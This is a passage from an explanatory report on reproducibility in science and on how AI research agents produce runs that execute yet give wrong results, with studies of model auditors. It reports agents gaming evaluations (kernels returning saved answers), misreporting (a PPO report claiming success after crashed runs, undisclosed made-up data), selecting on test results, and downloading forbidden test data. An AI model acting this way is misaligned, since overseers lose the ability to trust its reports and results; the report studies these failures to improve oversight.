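| Gave the same results | 85% | 58.2% fully, 32.8% partly | 54% precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Had coding errors | About 25% | 43.3% | |
| Held up under other reasonable analyses | 72% of significant estimates | | 74% of reanalyses, from a separate set of 100 papers |

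These success rates are far higher than the 4 to 6 percent for public notebooks, partly because the researchers fixed missing packages and broken file paths. The rates also depend heavily on what the original authors shared. In SCORE, checkers precisely reproduced 77 percent of papers when they had both the data and the code, compared with 11 percent when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

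Checkers found coding errors in about 25 percent of the economics and political science studies, while only 15 percent of the studies failed to reproduce. Even if every study that failed had a coding error, about a tenth of all the studies reproduced despite having one. The true share could be as high as a quarter. Some of the errors were serious, such as duplicating observations on a large scale or mislabeling the main treatment. Others made no difference to the conclusions. Brodeur and colleagues think 25 percent is probably an underestimate, because the checkers may have missed some errors and often didn't have the original data.

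The psychology project's teams found coding or reporting problems in 42 of their 67 reports (a few articles had more than one report). In 17 of the 67, or about a quarter, at least one problem could have affected the estimates, their significance or their interpretation.

A result can be fragile even if the analysis contains no errors. Brodeur's checkers changed analyses in ways they considered reasonable and looked at whether significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. Overall, 72 percent did. The share was only 45 percent when they used a different measure of the outcome, and 78 percent when they changed the control variables, which account for other influences on the outcome. Teams with more coding experience found less robust results, so the overall figure might have been lower if experts had checked every paper. An estimate that loses significance isn't necessarily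 false, though, and the typical effect in the reanalyses was almost the same size as in the original papers.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), part of SCORE, at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 studies. They reached the original conclusion in 74 percent of the reanalyses, no effect or an unclear result in 24 percent, and the opposite effect in 2 percent. But only 34 percent of the estimates were within a narrow range of the original. An overseer could therefore be fairly confident about the direction of a typical published effect, but much less confident about its size.

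SCORE also repeated 164 studies with new data, and 49 percent replicated by the most common standard. The effects were less than half as large as in the original studies. The researchers found that reproducibility, robustness and replicability were only weakly related. This suggests that a successful rerun raises the odds of replication only a little, as one would expect if most false findings come from sound calculations on misleading data. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a summary of the reproducibility results, calls a successful rerun a "baseline quality check".

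With language models, researchers can now check far more papers. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an automated check on the shared files of 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them (78 percent), counting those in appendices. This figure is hard to compare with Brodeur's 85 percent success rate, because a long article with one mismatch in an appendix would be flagged even if its main claims reproduced.

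Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much removing a single unit of data could change a result. In 963 of 1,908 articles, it changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent. An estimate close to zero can double or change sign after a tiny absolute change, and an article may report dozens of estimates, so the figure is more useful for choosing which results to check than for estimating how many are wrong.

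### What sharing made it possible to find

Shared data and code did a lot to expose these errors. Gihawi and colleagues needed both the original and the normalised counts to notice that zeros had turned into markers of cancer type, and they needed the code to show that the published method "worked" on empty data. Kapoor and Narayanan found the leakage in the civil-war papers by reviewing code.

A case from Duke University shows how much harder it is to check an analysis without clear records. In 2006, Potti and colleagues claimed that patterns of gene activity could predict whether a patient would respond to chemotherapy. Their data came from public collections, but they hadn't released code and data that were clearly linked. *Reproducible Research* (Peng and Hicks, 2020) describes how Keith Baggerly, Kevin Coombes and Jing Wang reconstructed the analysis. The correct procedure didn't give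 the published results. The three could reproduce them only by deliberately adding errors to their own code until the output matched.

Coombes and his colleagues in effect had to guess the mistakes, which they could have read directly if Potti and colleagues had shared a complete package. Peng and Hicks caution, however, that a full package might have brought the criticism forward by only a few months, because Coombes and his colleagues published it just a year after the original paper and the errors were numerous and complicated. Resolving the matter took years of further investigation, and the original paper was eventually withdrawn.

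The critique of the cancer microbiome paper took about three years, even though its authors had shared much more. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they do show that sharing files doesn't guarantee anyone will examine them soon. Peng and Hicks point out that someone can run an analysis without looking at the code or the data, and will then learn only that the code produces the reported results.

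Sharing data can also spread an error. More than a dozen teams built on the faulty cancer data, and two of the civil-war papers reused a dataset that already contained the leak. If those teams had collected their own data, they might have gotten a different answer. An error could spread the same way among AI agents if hundreds of them started from a dataset that one agent had cleaned, even if each kept a complete record of its own work.

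Which files people share also matters. In the psychology project, 74.6 percent of articles came with the full dataset for the final analysis, but only 46.3 percent had all the raw data. When teams started from the raw data, the share of articles that reproduced fully fell from 58.2 to 28.4 percent. Gihawi and colleagues could trace the false bacteria to human DNA because the original sequences were available from the Cancer Genome Atlas. They would have had far less evidence with only the final table of normalised values.

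Some of the psychology teams found signs that authors had changed the shared files after publication, so it is hard to know whether a mistake was in the original analysis. A hash of the files from the day of publication would show whether they had changed since. The overseer at the hospital would also want the database query that produced `admissions.csv`, to check whether the export had left anyone out.

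## AI agents' runs that executed and gave wrong results

Outsiders took years to work out what had gone wrong in some of those published analyses. Researchers can often do this much faster for AI agents, because agents log their steps and researchers can use the logs to find where thousands of runs failed.

### A simulator that repeats itself perfectly

The program PHREEQC simulates water chemistry, such as how adding sulphuric acid changes the acidity of water. The same input always gives the same result. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) used it in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* to test language models on 158 multiple-choice questions. For each question, an agent wrote an input file, ran the simulator and picked one of four answers.

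The researchers then reran the final simulation from 5,009 of the runs. The new output was identical to the stored output in 4,971 cases, and only the order of the lines differed in the other 38. Many of the answers were wrong, but an overseer who reran the simulations would have passed every run, so a right answer was no more likely to pass than a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 1).

In some runs, the software pasted the simulator's report into the agent's conversation. In others, it saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents. For questions with a numeric answer, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether any of the agent's simulations printed the correct value, whether the agent saw that value, and whether it then answered correctly. Each of the last two columns below counts only runs that passed the previous step.

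| Agent | Simulator's report | Accuracy, all questions | Computed the value | Saw it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Saved | 90.3% | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Pasted | 76.6% | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Saved | 73.4% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Pasted | 67.7% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Saved | 58.0% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
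| GPT-5.1 | Pasted | 65.8% | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Saved | 55.5% | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |

These models are older than today's best, which would probably score higher. But the first step was the weakest for every agent in the table. The simulator worked, but the agent's input described the wrong experiment. In 926 of the 1,039 runs that failed at this step, the agent's simulations printed none of the four possible answers. The instructions told agents to correct the input in such cases instead of picking the closest option.

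The agents often picked the closest option anyway, and sometimes it was right. For 5 to 31 percent of their correct numeric answers, depending on the group of runs, the agents had never seen the correct value. On 75 of the questions, a person who had used PHREEQC for eight years gave 60 right answers and two wrong ones, and declined to answer the other 13. The agents had no option to decline. The hospital's agent is in a worse position still, because it has no list of four possible accuracies to compare with its own.

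Agents also made mistakes in the later steps. One question asked for the pH after adding a little sulphuric acid to pure water. The simulator printed 2.751 in its report and 2.75065 in a second file that the agent had asked for. The agent opened only the second file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750, a wrong option. In cases where the model had a saved report and saw a number that could lead to this mistake, GPT-5.2 made it in 26 of 35, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of 35.

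Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the main cause. Telling the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 agents to round correctly made no consistent difference, but telling them to answer from the simulator's report raised the figures in the last column of the table to about 99 percent. An error in the third decimal place would seldom matter outside a test like this one, but sometimes the agent answered with a different quantity altogether, taken from its own file.

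An overseer could catch this last kind of mistake by comparing the answer with the simulator's report. That comparison wouldn't reveal a wrong input file, because the answer would still match the report. Zhang and colleagues could count the input-file failures only because they already knew the right answers.

### Simulations that solve the wrong equations

Engineers use simulators to predict how heat, fluids and materials behave. They have to choose the equations, and the simulator will solve them even if they don't describe the problem.

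Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature in the middle of a one-metre steel rod, one minute after someone heats one end to 100 °C. The whole rod starts at 20 °C, and the far end stays there. The temperature T at position x and time t follows this equation, in which α measures how fast heat spreads through steel:

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

After a minute the heat has spread only about ten centimetres, so the middle is still at 20 °C. If an agent leaves out the term on the left, the simulator solves this instead:

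0 = α ∂²T/∂x²

That equation describes the rod once its temperatures have stopped changing. They then fall in a straight line from 100 °C at one end to 20 °C at the other, so the middle is at 60 °C. The simulation runs without a warning and gives 60 °C on every rerun.

Agents can introduce this error while fixing another one. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write input files for MOOSE, an open-source engineering simulator. MOOSE reports an error if the part of the file that holds the time term refers to a material property that the agent forgot to define. Agents commonly respond by deleting that part, which clears the error message but also removes the time term from the physics being simulated.

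The researchers wrote 220 problems, each with an expert's input file. A fixed program reconstructed the equations from the agent's file and compared them with the expert's, feature by feature. The features include the terms of the equations, the conditions at the edges, the starting conditions and the treatment of time. Each feature j has a weight wⱼ, and fⱼ is 1 if the agent got it wrong and 0 otherwise:

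score = 1 − Σ wⱼfⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Song and colleagues counted a simulation as wrong if it scored below 0.85. The table gives the results as shares of all 220 problems, after the agents had repaired their files using only the simulator's error messages.

| Model | Ran | Ran and scored at least 0.85 | Ran but scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
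| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |

About half of the simulations that ran were therefore wrong. The exact share depends on the threshold, and "ran" is defined loosely, since a simulation counted if it started solving before its first error. Some mistakes also barely lower the score. For example, a wrong value for a material can leave it close to 1 even when the predicted temperatures are well off.

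Repairs made a successful run weaker evidence that the result was right. In a separate test where DeepSeek V4 Flash had access to the MOOSE documentation, 41.8 percent of its simulations ran at first, and 61 percent of those were right by the same threshold. After automatic fixes and a round of repairs from the error log, 74.1 percent ran, but 48 percent of those were right. About two-thirds of the additional simulations that ran were wrong.

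Song and colleagues also deliberately changed the equations, boundary values or coefficients in 30 correct simulations. All 30 altered simulations finished normally, so a check for successful execution caught none. Comparing agents' files with a written list of the intended equations did better, but 28 to 31 percent of all problems still ended in a simulation that ran and was wrong.

An overseer may not find the error by asking the agent about it. A good explanation is weak evidence about the code, because a model can explain the physics correctly and still leave a term out of the file. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) also describes some agents that defended incorrect physics with sophisticated, consistent arguments and answered further questions only with more elaborate justifications.

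### Silent departures from the method

In machine learning, the equivalent of a missing term is an experiment that differs from the one the agent was supposed to run. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent reproduce 30 well-known methods. They report that 93 percent of the runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 reproductions did not have any of five kinds of fault. Many of the other 17 had more than one.

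| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the method missing or replaced | 5 | The agent tested BERT, a language model, on tasks of its own choosing |
| Training or test procedure changed | 6 | The agent trained a summarising model from scratch instead of loading the trained one |
| Experiment too small, so the conclusion reversed | 4 | A cut-down image model beat the full one when data were scarce |
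| Results saved under unexpected names | 2 | The checking program could not find the accuracy |
| Experiment incomplete | 16 | The agent left out a main dataset |

An agent can get an excellent score by replacing the core of a method. Suppose it has to build a system that searches for relevant passages and then has a language model use them to answer questions, but the language model fails to start. The agent instead writes a short function that takes the correct answer from the test file and returns it if it appears in the passages found. If the search finds a passage containing the answer for 420 of 1,000 questions, the log records an accuracy of 42 percent.

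That figure is believable, but the function needs the correct answers as an input, so it would be useless for a new question. An overseer who read the code could spot this.

Yu and colleagues' main example of a missing core is a substitution much like this one. But they describe the same run differently in their appendix, where the language model answered from memory whenever the search failed and got 1.8 percent right instead of 42.1. It is hard to know which version is correct, so the lookup is better used as an illustration than as a documented case.

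Two other runs are clearer. In one, the agent was reproducing PPO, a method for training programs by trial and error. All nine of its continuous-control experiments, which used simulated robots, crashed. Its report still claimed success at continuous control, based on a simple game in which the program can only push a cart left or right. Comparing the report with the log would have exposed the false claim.

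In the other run, the agent failed to download the trained version of PEGASUS, a model for summarising text, so it trained a new one on 50,000 examples. The new model scored 32 percent below one older system and 55 percent below another, although the original had beaten such systems. An overseer who trusted the run would conclude that PEGASUS doesn't work. The code, log and scores could all be consistent with that conclusion, because the agent did train and test a bad model.

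Yu and colleagues do not report testing their fault detection against independent labels, so the number of missed faults and false alarms is unknown. One part checks whether the code contains the required components, and another uses a language model to review the run. A program then sorts the findings by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" and "never started". If the language model wrote that the agent had correctly avoided training from scratch, that could trigger the same match. For one object-detection run, Yu and colleagues attribute the problem to either unusual settings or inconsistent scoring, but do not establish which.

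The faults also vary in seriousness. A badly named file doesn't make a result false, and an incomplete experiment is misleading only if the report hides the gap. Excluding the runs with only these two kinds of fault leaves 12 of the 30. Counting even those 12 may be too harsh, because the agents had limited time and hardware. The instructions for one task allowed 18 hours on a laptop's graphics chip and permitted a smaller-scale experiment. Still, the agents were given written requirements for each method, and many departed from them.

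### Speedups that came from a faulty test

A faulty test can also give a false score to a program that does what its author intended. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that rewrites kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana reported large speedups and published the kernels. Outsiders soon found that some of the speedups came from a flaw in the evaluation.

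In a new evaluation of the published kernels in *EvoEngineer* (2025), the typical speedup fell from 1.13 to 0.82, so the typical kernel was slower than the code it replaced. The number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The earlier figures came from scripts that were not public, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable. The agent did have some skill, since a replication with the flaw fixed got median speedups of 1.10 and 1.19 in two comparisons.

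*Kevin* (2025), a paper about a different agent, explains how a flaw of this type works. A public test called KernelBench ran the original code first and then the new kernel, which received the same piece of memory for its answer, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that computed only a tenth of the numbers would pass the accuracy check, because the rest were already filled in, and would also look very fast. Running the new kernel first solved the problem.

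Publishing the kernels helped because other people could run them under a different test. Agents have continued to find such loopholes. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5 percent of all submissions, for exploiting the evaluation. Some saved the correct answer during the accuracy check and returned it during the timed run instead of recomputing it.

### Kosmos and the statements that no single step supports

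Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, keeps about as full a record of its work as advocates of provenance could ask for. It takes a dataset and a broad question and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It cites a notebook or a paper for every statement in its final reports.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists whether each of 102 statements from three reports was accurate. Without seeing the cited code or papers, the experts analysed the data themselves or searched the literature, so they tested the statements rather than the record behind them. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

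| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

In one of the inaccurate data statements, Kosmos reported a very strong link between a type of fat in the brain and a molecule called carnosine in mice that researchers had kept warm. The expert started from the original data and found only a weak link that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3), and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice.

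Synthesis statements combine or interpret findings. In the same study, one type of fat made up 31.0 percent of its class in cooled mice and 30.0 percent in warm ones. Kosmos inferred that the brain changes its fats to cope with cold. An expert rejected this. The difference was small, and untreated mice, at 30.6 percent, did not differ significantly from either group. Kosmos could have calculated all three percentages correctly and still had no good reason for its conclusion.

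A data statement more or less repeats the output of a notebook. The notebooks cited for a synthesis contain its ingredients, but no code calculates the conclusion, such as whether a one-point difference protects a brain. This probably explains much of the drop from 85.5 percent for data statements to 57.9 percent for syntheses. Mitchener and colleagues also suspect that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable ones.

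In another case from the same dataset, Kosmos matched the human scientists' estimates for 15 molecules almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). It then ruled out one explanation for the changes, that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch. Testing that explanation properly requires measurements over time, but the dataset only had the amount of each molecule at one moment, so better code would not have helped.

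The 57.9 percent figure may overstate the reliability of synthesis statements, because experts were told to assume that the findings behind each one were correct. Suppose a synthesis needs two data findings to be right, and each has an 85.5 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that both findings and the inference are sound is 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579, or about 42 percent. The conclusion could still be true if a finding or the inference is wrong.

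With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 77 percent. Kosmos's developers chose the three reports, which they call representative, and statements from one report may share the same mistakes. In an outside test, *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) examined three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation and found one well supported, one uncertain and one false. The false one linked a group of five genes to cells' response to radiation, but about three-quarters of randomly chosen groups did at least as well.

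Every statement in a Kosmos report has a citation, so the presence of a citation doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. A typical report makes 75 to 100 claims, and at the overall accuracy rate of 79.4 percent, about 15 to 20 of them would be wrong. The citations show readers where to start checking, and outside auditors have since gone through some of the notebooks. But Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic method can reliably identify the wrong claims, so scientists who know the field have to find them.

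## What auditors find when they read the record

A research agent such as Kosmos produces far more code and logs than a scientist will read before deciding whether to trust its report. Several research groups have therefore tried model auditors, which are language models that read an agent's work and report errors. To test an auditor, the groups plant errors or label real ones in advance, then count how many it finds.

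What auditors find depends heavily on the kind of error. If the report and the record disagree, an auditor can find the mistake by comparing them, without knowing any medicine or statistics. A consistent error, like the hospital's leak, is shared by the code, log and report, so the auditor has to compare the record with something outside it, such as a rule about splitting data, a fresh calculation or knowledge of the subject.

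### Picking experiments by their test results

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run experiments and write papers about them. They invented a task so that neither system could have been trained on it. A program has to accept or reject a row of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, for example that the row has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red.

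The auditors' most serious finding was that both systems let test results influence which of their experiments they developed further or reported. Machine-learning researchers normally compare models on validation data, a separate part of the dataset, and save the test data for one final measurement.

To show this, Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments in which one experiment scored best on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test results, so that experiment had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test data would have kept choosing the same experiments.

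| Experiment chosen (share of 200 choices) | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results about half the time. The hospital's agent would do much the same if it reported whichever of its 20 models had the highest test accuracy.

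The researchers also looked for data leakage. They flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, so even a model that knew the hidden rule should have scored only about 80 or 70 percent. They found no sign that either system trained on the test data. But four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported accuracies between 97 and 100 percent. In those runs, the system had used a smaller sample or data it had made up. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither of the resulting papers mentioned it.

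Some of the systems' other choices were merely arbitrary. When Agent Laboratory had to pick datasets from a list of 20, it took the first four 82.4 percent of the time, however the list was ordered. A reader of the finished paper would see four reasonable datasets and could not tell why the system had chosen them.

### The same projects with and without their logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a model auditor could detect such faults. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered yes or no after reading either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. The last two columns give the shares of faulty and sound projects that it flagged when it had the paper, logs and code.

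| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the papers alone, the auditor did little better than guessing, which would be right 50 percent of the time. It passed 55.7 percent of the sound projects and 53.0 percent of the faulty ones, so a sound project was only about 1.05 times as likely to pass as a faulty one (the likelihood ratio). With the logs and code, it passed 70.0 percent of the sound projects and 21.7 percent of the faulty ones, a ratio of about 3.2. An overseer who initially gave a project a 60 percent chance of being free of the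 fault would raise that to 61 percent after a pass based on the papers alone, or to 83 percent after a pass with the logs and code.

This is good evidence for keeping records, and Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with any paper an AI system writes. But the auditor had an easier task than an overseer usually does, because its instructions named the fault and listed signs of it. The researchers also created many of the faulty projects themselves. To produce data leakage, for example, they edited the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match. The auditor could still find the leak, because training on test data breaks a rule it had been given.

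With the full record, selection on test results was the hardest fault to find, even though the auditor had the code and logs of every attempt. Newer models would probably be better at finding all the faults, but no model could find the selection if the agent had kept only the winning run.

This kind of auditor did much worse in a later test on real projects. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 96 projects by AutoSOTA, an automated research system. In 28 of them, the code did not match the report or had another fault, most often an algorithm that differed from its description (ten projects) or data leakage (seven). They compared three auditors, all using the same language model. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

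| Auditor | Flagged, of 28 faulty projects | Flagged, of 68 others | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' method, adapted | 28 | 66 | Too few passes to tell |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 19 | 47 | 1.0 |
| ReAgent, Shen and colleagues' own system | 23 | 16 | 4.3 |

The adapted method flagged nearly every project, so it caught all the faulty ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since Luo and colleagues designed their method for other faults. Codex is arguably the more worrying case, because an overseer might well ask a general coding agent to review a project, and here its approval was no evidence that the project was sound. ReAgent did better by first listing the claims in the report and then looking for the code behind each one.

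Shen and colleagues also checked which projects reproduced their reported numbers when rerun. Of the 68 projects without a fault, 25 did, as did 8 of the 28 faulty ones, so a successful rerun was only weak evidence that a project had no fault, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. ReAgent flagged seven of those eight faulty projects by reading the code. The sample left out another 92 AutoSOTA projects, mostly because their data or trained models were unavailable. The researchers also note that a project can match its report perfectly and still rest on a badly designed experiment.

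### Altered claims in a well-organised record

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research agent whose developers designed its record for auditing. The agent saves its full state after every step, along with each version of its code, and writes a readable summary of its questions and findings. An auditor can search all of this but can't change it.

The developers tested the record on a project to classify variable stars, whose brightness changes over time. They took 50 claims from the agent's final report and had a language model alter 25 of them to make the work look better. Some alterations inflated a number or a sample size, while others removed a caveat or described a validation step that never happened. An auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The developers repeated this with five different selections of 25 claims.

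The auditor's score is F1, which combines the share of altered claims it caught with the share of its flagged claims that were actually altered. A perfect auditor scores 1. With the record, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965, about what it would get by catching 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagging one other. With only the report, it scored 0.268, about the same as catching four and wrongly flagging one. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the record the auditor can't have flagged many.

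The same auditor scored lower on the records of Kosmos and of a general coding agent that had worked on the same stars. Much of the evidence it missed was in those records but hard to find. In Kosmos's report, the share of stars with measurements in one colour band had been altered from 44.3 to 58.7 percent. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary only pointed to another file that contained the true figure. The coding agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate its model, and the alteration removed a warning about this from its report. All three audits missed the change, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

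So an overseer needs a record that is organised as well as complete. The size of the benefit from DiscoveryAgent's format is less certain, because its own developers ran the comparison and the alterations differed between the three reports. The developers checked for differences in difficulty, and their agent's record still did better.

A more basic limit is that every alteration was designed to contradict the record. The test's developers caution that the scores measure how well auditors detect errors in research traces, not whether the science is correct. The test counts every unaltered claim as right, although Kosmos's own developers found about a fifth of its statements inaccurate. An auditor would have lost points for recognising one of those false statements and calling it misrepresented.

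On real runs, model auditors seem to do somewhat worse. In *RECLAIM*, Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether agents had reproduced the claims of published papers, sometimes by writing its own scripts to recalculate scores from the saved outputs. Measured against human grades on 396 runs, its F1 was 0.82. Only one person graded each run, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

### Eight reviewers and 36 planted errors

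DiscoveryAgent's developers also tested whether an auditor helps human reviewers. They had a paper written about one of the agent's projects, on predicting how mutations affect proteins, and planted 36 errors in it. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper. Four had the paper and the code and were not allowed to use AI. The other four also had the agent's saved steps and a model auditor they could question.

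| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With saved steps and auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

An average of 0.25 means that the four reviewers without the auditor found one planted error between them. Even those with the auditor missed more than 90 percent of the errors on average. The developers had already removed the easiest errors and those that nobody could plausibly find in an hour, so we can't infer much from that figure about how many ordinary mistakes a reviewer would miss.

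The experiment can't separate the value of the record from the value of having an AI assistant, because the first group had neither. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary coding assistant would have helped settle this. Each group also had only four people. Of the 33 problems the assisted reviewers reported, 19 matched none of the planted errors. Some of those may have been false alarms and others real mistakes in the agent's original work.

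The auditor could also be wrong. In one session it reported a statistical inconsistency, and the reviewer pointed to a figure that seemed to contradict it. The auditor then withdrew the claim because the two numbers measured different things. If the reviewer had trusted the auditor completely, they would have reported an error that didn't exist.

### A forbidden download and a family of genes

The developers' auditors also found mistakes that nobody had planted. In an earlier version of the protein project, the agent had downloaded test data from the internet against its instructions and later used saved predictions that came with the data. An auditor traced those predictions to the download event in the record and identified the research round in which it happened. The developers restored the agent's state from the end of the fifth round, blocked the relevant websites and ran the project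 again from the sixth. They excluded Kosmos from the comparison because it had also found the benchmark's answers online.

Catching another mistake required knowledge of biology. In a genetics project, the agent set out to compare paralogs, which are genes copied from the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as one family. Many of these genes have little in common except that they code for molecules on the surface of cells. A later audit found the mistake, which undermined that round's conclusion. Comparing the code with the agent's description would not have revealed it, because the code grouped the genes exactly as the agent intended.

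### False numbers in the report and in the log

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* compares the two kinds of error most directly. Its author, Zhaohe Dong, directed an AI agent that designed and ran the studies. The agent started with 74 short scientific programs that had passed tests written by scientists. It packaged each program with its inputs, a log, a results file and a one-paragraph report that cited the source passage for every number. It then made a faulty copy of each package.

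In 49 of the copies, the files contradicted one another. For example, the report might have two digits swapped, or a result might have the wrong sign. In the other 25, the log, results file and report all gave the same fabricated number, either a thousand times too large or 5 percent off, and only the program still gave the right answer.

A deterministic check compared each number with the passage cited for it. A model auditor also read each package four times, and a package counted as flagged if any reading found a serious error.

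| Packages | Flagged by the source check | Flagged by the model auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 49 with contradictory files | 49 | Not a separate test, since the auditor had seen the check's findings |
| 25 with consistent fabrications | 0 | 23 |
| 74 sound packages | 0 | 12 |

The auditor usually caught fabrications by working out the result itself. One report gave 1,000 as the divergence between two probability distributions, a measure of how much they differ, and the auditor calculated from the inputs that it should be 1. The auditor's reasoning was sound for 21 of the 23 fabrications. In the other two, it flagged the right package because of a wrong calculation.

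Eight of the 12 flags on sound packages were also correct. Some reports stated that the program had run on the inputs in a certain file, when the inputs were written into the command that ran it. Others described a quantity as having no unit although the program's documentation gave one. These were real defects in the record, but the reported numbers were right in all eight cases. The other four flags were mistakes, including one for a syntax error that didn't exist. AI models made these judgements, and no person checked them.

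The source check's perfect score on contradictory files may not carry over to real agents. An agent that confuses two results would probably cite the line it copied from, so the number would match the cited passage. This could happen often, since most of the unsupported numbers Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were misattributed.

### What a pass is worth

Dong's counts are enough to work out likelihood ratios. For a right result compared with a consistent fabrication, a pass from the source check is worth nothing:

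LR = (74/74) / (25/25) = 1

The model auditor passed 62 of the 74 sound packages and two of the 25 fabrications:

LR = (62/74) / (2/25) ≈ 10

For all 74 planted faults together, the source check does better than it did on fabrications, because it caught every contradiction:

LR = (74/74) / (25/74) ≈ 3

If the overseer starts out 60 percent confident, a pass leaves her confidence unchanged in the first case and raises it to 94 percent in the second and 82 percent in the third. If fabrication were the only danger, a flag from the model auditor would lower her confidence to about 21 percent.

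The likelihood ratio of 3 comes from planting about twice as many contradictions as fabrications. If a check passes every right result, catches every contradiction and misses every consistent error, its likelihood ratio is 1/c, where c is the share of wrong results that are consistent errors.

| Share of wrong results that are consistent errors | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass, starting from 60% |
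|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 94% |
| 34% (the planted faults) | 3 | 82% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 68% |
| 95% | 1.05 | 61% |

Nobody has a good estimate of this share for working agents, and using the check is likely to increase it. If an agent runs the source check on its own report and fixes every contradiction it finds, the remaining errors will be consistent ones. Dong also warns that someone could use the published results to deliberately fool the check by writing the same false number everywhere.

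The model auditor's ratio of 10 is uncertain because it depends on only two misses. If the auditor had also missed the two fabrications it flagged by luck, the ratio would be about 5. With a sample of 25, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent, which would make the ratio about 3.

These fabrications also differed from the hospital's leak in that their code was right. Rerunning the programs exposed all but four of the 74 faults. In those four, the true result was so close to zero that the error fell within the tolerance for small differences. Passing the rerun therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 18. At the hospital, the model auditor would have to notice the faulty split in the code instead of recalculating a short formula.

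### Mistakes in the code

A separate study in the same paper tested the auditor on this harder task. It read 81 pieces of scientific code that had failed scientists' tests and 150 that had passed, without seeing the tests. Each piece was one step of a larger problem. When the instructions began with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 87.7 percent of the failing code but also 68.7 percent of the passing code, sometimes because a single step didn't solve the entire problem.

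With new instructions that focused on the step, the auditor flagged 72.8 percent of the failing code and 36.0 percent of the passing code. The absence of a flag then had a likelihood ratio of 64.0 / 27.2, or about 2.4, in favor of the code being right, which would raise an overseer's confidence from 60 to 78 percent. That is useful, but much weaker than the ratio of 10 for false numbers in the log. The auditor may be better than these figures indicate, because experts have found that the benchmark contains contradictory instructions and tests that reject correct answers.

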